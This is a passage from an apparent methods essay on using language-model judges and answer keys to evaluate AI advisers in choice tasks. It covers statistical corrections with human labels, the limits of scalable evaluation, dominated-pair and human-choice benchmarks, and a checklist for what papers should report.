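This version handles shared errors only if the researcher measures q₀ and q₁ on the tested model's own choices. Measuring them once and reusing them for every model saves a lot of human labelling, but it can make comparisons between models less accurate. In an example from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two models answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large, used as the judge, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both results with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points.

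The judge was much worse at grading Gemma than at grading Qwen. Fiedler measures this with J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for a judge whose marks carry no information and 1 for a perfect one. J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. The shared correction can also mislead when the values of J are similar. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the values of J did not clearly differ, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

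Even a correct adjustment may not be worth making. Lee and colleagues compare it with ignoring the key and grading the model directly with the same number of human answers. If q₀ and q₁ are equal, their result implies that the key must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can be more precise. A key that is right 90% of the time helps only for models whose accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judge models they tried was good enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of AI answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another test of AI answers.

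### Adding human answers to a large test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the average distortion directly. Applied to choice tasks, the method has three steps.

1. Grade the tested model on all the tasks with the key.
2. Grade it again with people's answers on a random subset.
3. Add the average difference on the subset, human grade minus key grade, to the result from step 1.

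Suppose a model scores 84% on 2,000 tasks. On a random 200 of them, it scores 86% by the key and 77% by people's answers. The key is 9 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 84 − 9 = 75%. An approximate 95% interval is

75% ± 1.96 · √(s_d² / n + s_f² / N)

where s_d² is the variance of the difference between the two grades, s_f² is the variance of the key's grades, n is 200 and N is 2,000. (Strictly, the formula assumes that the 200 tasks are separate from the 2,000, but the overlap hardly matters here.) The percentages alone don't determine s_d², because many patterns of disagreement produce the same 9 points.

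| Tasks where only the key marks the model right | Tasks where only people mark it right | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 75% ± 4.3 |
| 22 | 4 | 75% ± 5.1 |
| 30 | 12 | 75% ± 6.4 |

The 200 human answers alone would give 77% ± 5.8, so the key makes the estimate more precise in the first two rows and less precise in the last.

Later versions of the method avoid that loss by giving the key less weight when it correlates poorly with people's grades. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026), the key with the best weight saves a share of human labels roughly equal to the square of that correlation, provided it grades far more tasks than people do. In the second row the correlation is 0.60, so the key could save about 36% of the human labels. In the third row it could save about 11%.

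Gao and colleagues tested the method on machine translation, using texts with human scores for every system. With a language-model judge alone, intervals that should have contained the true difference between two systems 95% of the time did so about 30% of the time. Adding a small sample of human scores brought the figure close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human scores alone. They also recommend testing both systems on the same material, because separate material raised the variance of the combined estimates by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. Two flat-hunting advisers should likewise be tested on the same pairs of flats.

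The method needs a subset that represents all the tasks. If people label only the pairs they find easy, the correction will be too small for the rest. The interval also assumes that the tasks are independent and that nobody adjusted the key to fit the 200 human answers. Pairs built from the same pool of statements are not independent. Lee and colleagues point out that the average difference may no longer apply if the human answers come from an older set of tasks on which the model was right more or less often. The formula with q₀ and q₁ still works there, as long as those two rates have stayed the same. A researcher who can draw a fresh random subset for each tested model has little reason to prefer that formula.

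Even a perfect correction fixes only the average. The researcher learns that the model is right on about 75% of the tasks, but not which of the other 1,800 reference answers are wrong. That is enough to compare advisers, but not to tell a tenant which flat to rent or to train a model on the answers.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, argue for human answers in economics, where researchers use models to label large collections of text and then study how the labels relate to other variables. They found that without a validation sample, the choice of model and the wording of the prompt could change the size, sign and statistical significance of an estimated relationship. Their framework starts from the measurement a researcher would make with unlimited time and money. For the flats, that might mean having fifty tenants with the same job and budget visit both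 and choose one. A researcher who can't describe such a procedure has nothing to validate the scores against.

### Why a better correction can't save many more labels

A good model makes few mistakes, so even a good answer key may be wrong about as often as the model is. Suppose each is right on 90% of two-option tasks, with independent errors. They then disagree on 18% of tasks. Scoring against the key counts all of these as model errors, but the model is right on half of them.

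Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the tested model, the squared correlation between its grades and the true ones is at most 0.5. As a result, no unbiased method that works from random samples can get more precision from 100 true labels than 200 would give on their own, however many tasks the judge grades. In the example with 90% accuracy, the squared correlation is 0.39, and 100 labels give at most the precision of 164.

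In their experiments, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers helped a little. The limit on the gain is higher if judging is easier than the task itself. With the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could make each label worth up to four without a judge. It is doubtful that choice tasks offer that advantage, because scoring the statements about two flats takes much the same judgement as choosing between the flats.

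Dorner and colleagues also show why a researcher can't rely on the ranking without human answers. Suppose the key is right on 80 tasks out of 100, and three advisers are right on all of those plus 5, 10 and 15 of the others. Their true scores are 85, 90 and 95, but scoring them against the key gives 95, 90 and 85, which reverses the ranking. The limit applies to human judges as well. If crowdworkers judge what suits a tenant less accurately than the tested model does, using their answers only slightly reduces the number of labels needed from tenants.

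Some researchers try to correct the judge by removing a known bias, such as a preference for long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this helps when people don't share the preference and hurts when they do. In a set of summaries with human quality scores, people also preferred the longer ones, and adjusting for length made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. Halving a rating model's commute scores on the suspicion that they are too high carries the same risk, since tenants may really hate commuting. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's measured error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between groups of outputs. With flats, a researcher could measure error rates separately for narrow and wide margins, which is safer than guessing where the errors are.

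### Weights that the experimenter assigns

If people have to answer a few hundred tasks anyway, it may be better to use a reference that needs no impact ratings. The cleanest is a set of weights that the researchers choose themselves, as Plunkett and colleagues did for their invented condo buyers. They fine-tuned language models on example choices that followed those weights, then asked the models how much each attribute counted.

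The models could describe with some accuracy the weights they had learned. Further training on such descriptions made them more accurate, and the improvement carried over to decisions that the fine-tuning had not taught. This is stronger evidence about self-knowledge than Freedman and Toni could get from weights they had to infer, because the experimenters had trained the preferences into the models themselves.

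Assigned weights give a test of advice an answer key without rating errors. If the buyer is assigned a preference for an extra bedroom twice as strong as that for a balcony, that ratio is correct by definition. But the key is correct only for an invented person whose preferences follow the additive rule exactly. The test can show whether an adviser finds out what a client wants and applies it consistently, but not whether the adviser would notice that a real client's preferences don't follow that rule or that the client has described them badly. Teaching the weights to a model also requires access to fine-tuning.

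### Options that are better by design

Researchers can avoid weights by making one option at least as good as the other in every relevant respect and better in at least one. Castleman, Shen and colleagues did this with job applications in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories and had models list each job's required and preferred qualifications. A model then wrote a basic résumé with exactly the required qualifications. Removing some of these produced a weaker candidate, and adding some preferred qualifications produced a stronger one.

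The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand, removed four with minor errors, and filtered out pairs whose résumés differed by fewer than 120 characters. They then asked nine language models to pick the better candidate or abstain. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 96% of the time, but many others were right less than 95% of the time, and they did worse when the résumés were more alike. When two candidates had the same qualifications and differed only in signs of race or gender, the models often picked one instead of abstaining.

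For the flats, the equivalent is to copy Flat A and add a lift to the copy, keeping the rent the same. Only tenants who would use the lift have a reason to prefer the copy, but no sensible tenant would prefer the original. An adviser who recommends the original has therefore made a mistake, whatever the lift is worth. This makes the answer key far more reliable than one built from impact scores, and questions of this kind are easy to produce in large numbers.

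The answer key still depends on someone knowing whether each attribute counts for or against an option. An employer might see an extra degree as a sign that a candidate will soon leave, and a tenant might dislike a lively street. The larger problem is that these pairs contain no trade-offs, so a model that merely counts qualifications would get every one right. Castleman and colleagues therefore treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient. A model could pass and still be unable to weigh a lift against a shorter commute when choosing between flats.

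### Letting people's choices be the reference

Using people's choices as the reference brings trade-offs back. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) uses 1,000 questions that asked people to choose between gambles described in words. The dataset's creators drew the payoffs and probabilities at random, and a language model turned them into descriptions without numbers. About 31 people answered each question, and their bonuses depended on how much their chosen gambles paid. The reference is the share of people who chose each option.

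One of their examples shows how much the wording matters. Option A pays 1 for certain, while Option B pays 5 with probability 0.23 and 2 otherwise, so B is better whatever happens. The descriptions presented A as consistent but unable to surprise, and B as a chance of a larger gain for risk-takers. Both descriptions are accurate, and a careful reader could reasonably choose A. The option with the better payoffs can therefore differ from the one people choose after reading the descriptions, and a researcher has to decide which one an adviser should match.

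After fine-tuning on 900 of the questions, GPT-4o correctly predicted the majority choice in 87% of the remaining 100. Its estimates of the share choosing A were typically off by about 11 percentage points. Models that played the part of participants, with a regression to adjust their answers, were typically off by 13 to 15 points. The method closest to impact scores did worst, with a typical error of about 20 points. It had a model judge which option was better on features from a theory of choice, such as the worst possible outcome, and used a regression to combine the judgements. Those features came from research on numerical gambles, so statements about flats might do better. Still, the result gives little reason to break a description into scored parts when a few hundred human choices are available for training.

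Those choices are expensive to collect, because a thousand questions with 31 people each require about 31,000 paid answers. Even then, the result for each question is uncertain by up to 18 percentage points either way. The gambles also have real but small stakes, and they don't involve considerations such as damp walls or difficult neighbours.

### Dilemmas that people really faced

*Computational Analysis of 100K Choice Dilemmas* (Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues, 2025) uses some of the most realistic choices, taken from posts on Reddit advice forums. GPT-3.5 picked out posts that described a choice between exactly two options, such as whether to take a job in another city, and then wrote three benefits and three costs for each option. A second program compared these reasons with 207 attributes from earlier research, including money, loyalty and tradition.

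People who read a sample of 100 dilemmas judged 96% of the extracted options and 90% of the extracted reasons to be accurate. The topics were also representative of difficult decisions more widely. When about 500 Americans described important dilemmas from their own lives, the attribute frequencies correlated at 0.90 with those in the main forum.

The attributes predicted choices only modestly. Participants each rated their preferences in eight dilemmas, and the researchers fitted a weighted sum of attributes to each person's ratings. This explained 24% of the variation, compared with 14% for randomly generated attributes. Random attributes can explain that much because there are only eight ratings to fit, so the real contribution is closer to the ten-point difference. In another study, participants listed their own thoughts about a dilemma and marked each as a benefit or a cost of one option.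 Counting the benefits and costs explained 42% of the variation in preferences for one set of dilemmas and 32% for another. A person's own reasons, weighted equally, may therefore be a better starting point than a model's reasons with carefully estimated weights, although the two studies used different designs.

No one knows what the people who wrote the posts should have done, so the dataset has no answer key. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) reused 5,728 of the dilemmas to study which values language models favour, which doesn't require one. They labelled the main value behind each option and recorded which option three models chose. All three favoured exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection to others. This finding would stand even if every choice were defensible.

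Forum posts also leave out most routine decisions, which people rarely ask strangers about, and anything the writer didn't notice or wasn't willing to admit. The posts are public and date from before 2023, so a tested model may have been trained on them and their replies. Newly invented flats avoid that problem, which is one reason to combine the approaches. A researcher could use dominated pairs to catch plain mistakes, real dilemmas to choose which trade-offs to include, and human choices on a random subset to correct the results.

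### What a paper should report

Fiedler ends with a checklist for studies that use model judges, and says that researchers who find signs of trouble should weaken their claims instead of picking the most favourable estimate. Readers of choice tasks with model-made answers need at least the following.

1. What "correct" means, whether the rating model's own choice, most people's choice or the better option for the person described. Otherwise a study of one model's preferences can pass for a study of good advice.
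2. The full rating prompt, with the person, the goal and the baseline. Readers can then see whether the scores measure importance in general or count the same half hour twice.
3. Which models wrote the statements, scored them and took the test, with the results under a second key from an unrelated model. A lead that vanishes under the second key probably came from shared errors.
4. How many pairs the researchers discarded and why, with results for narrow and wide margins. This exposes a key that works only on easy choices.
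5. How well simple rules do, such as counting the favourable statements. If they match the tested models, the tasks don't measure judgement.
6. How many pairs people answered, how the researchers selected those pairs and people, and how often people agreed with one another. A correction from a convenient subset may not apply to the rest.
7. The key's error rates for each tested model, and the raw and corrected results with intervals that include the uncertainty in the human answers. These would reveal a comparison that points the wrong way, as the one between Gemma and Qwen did.
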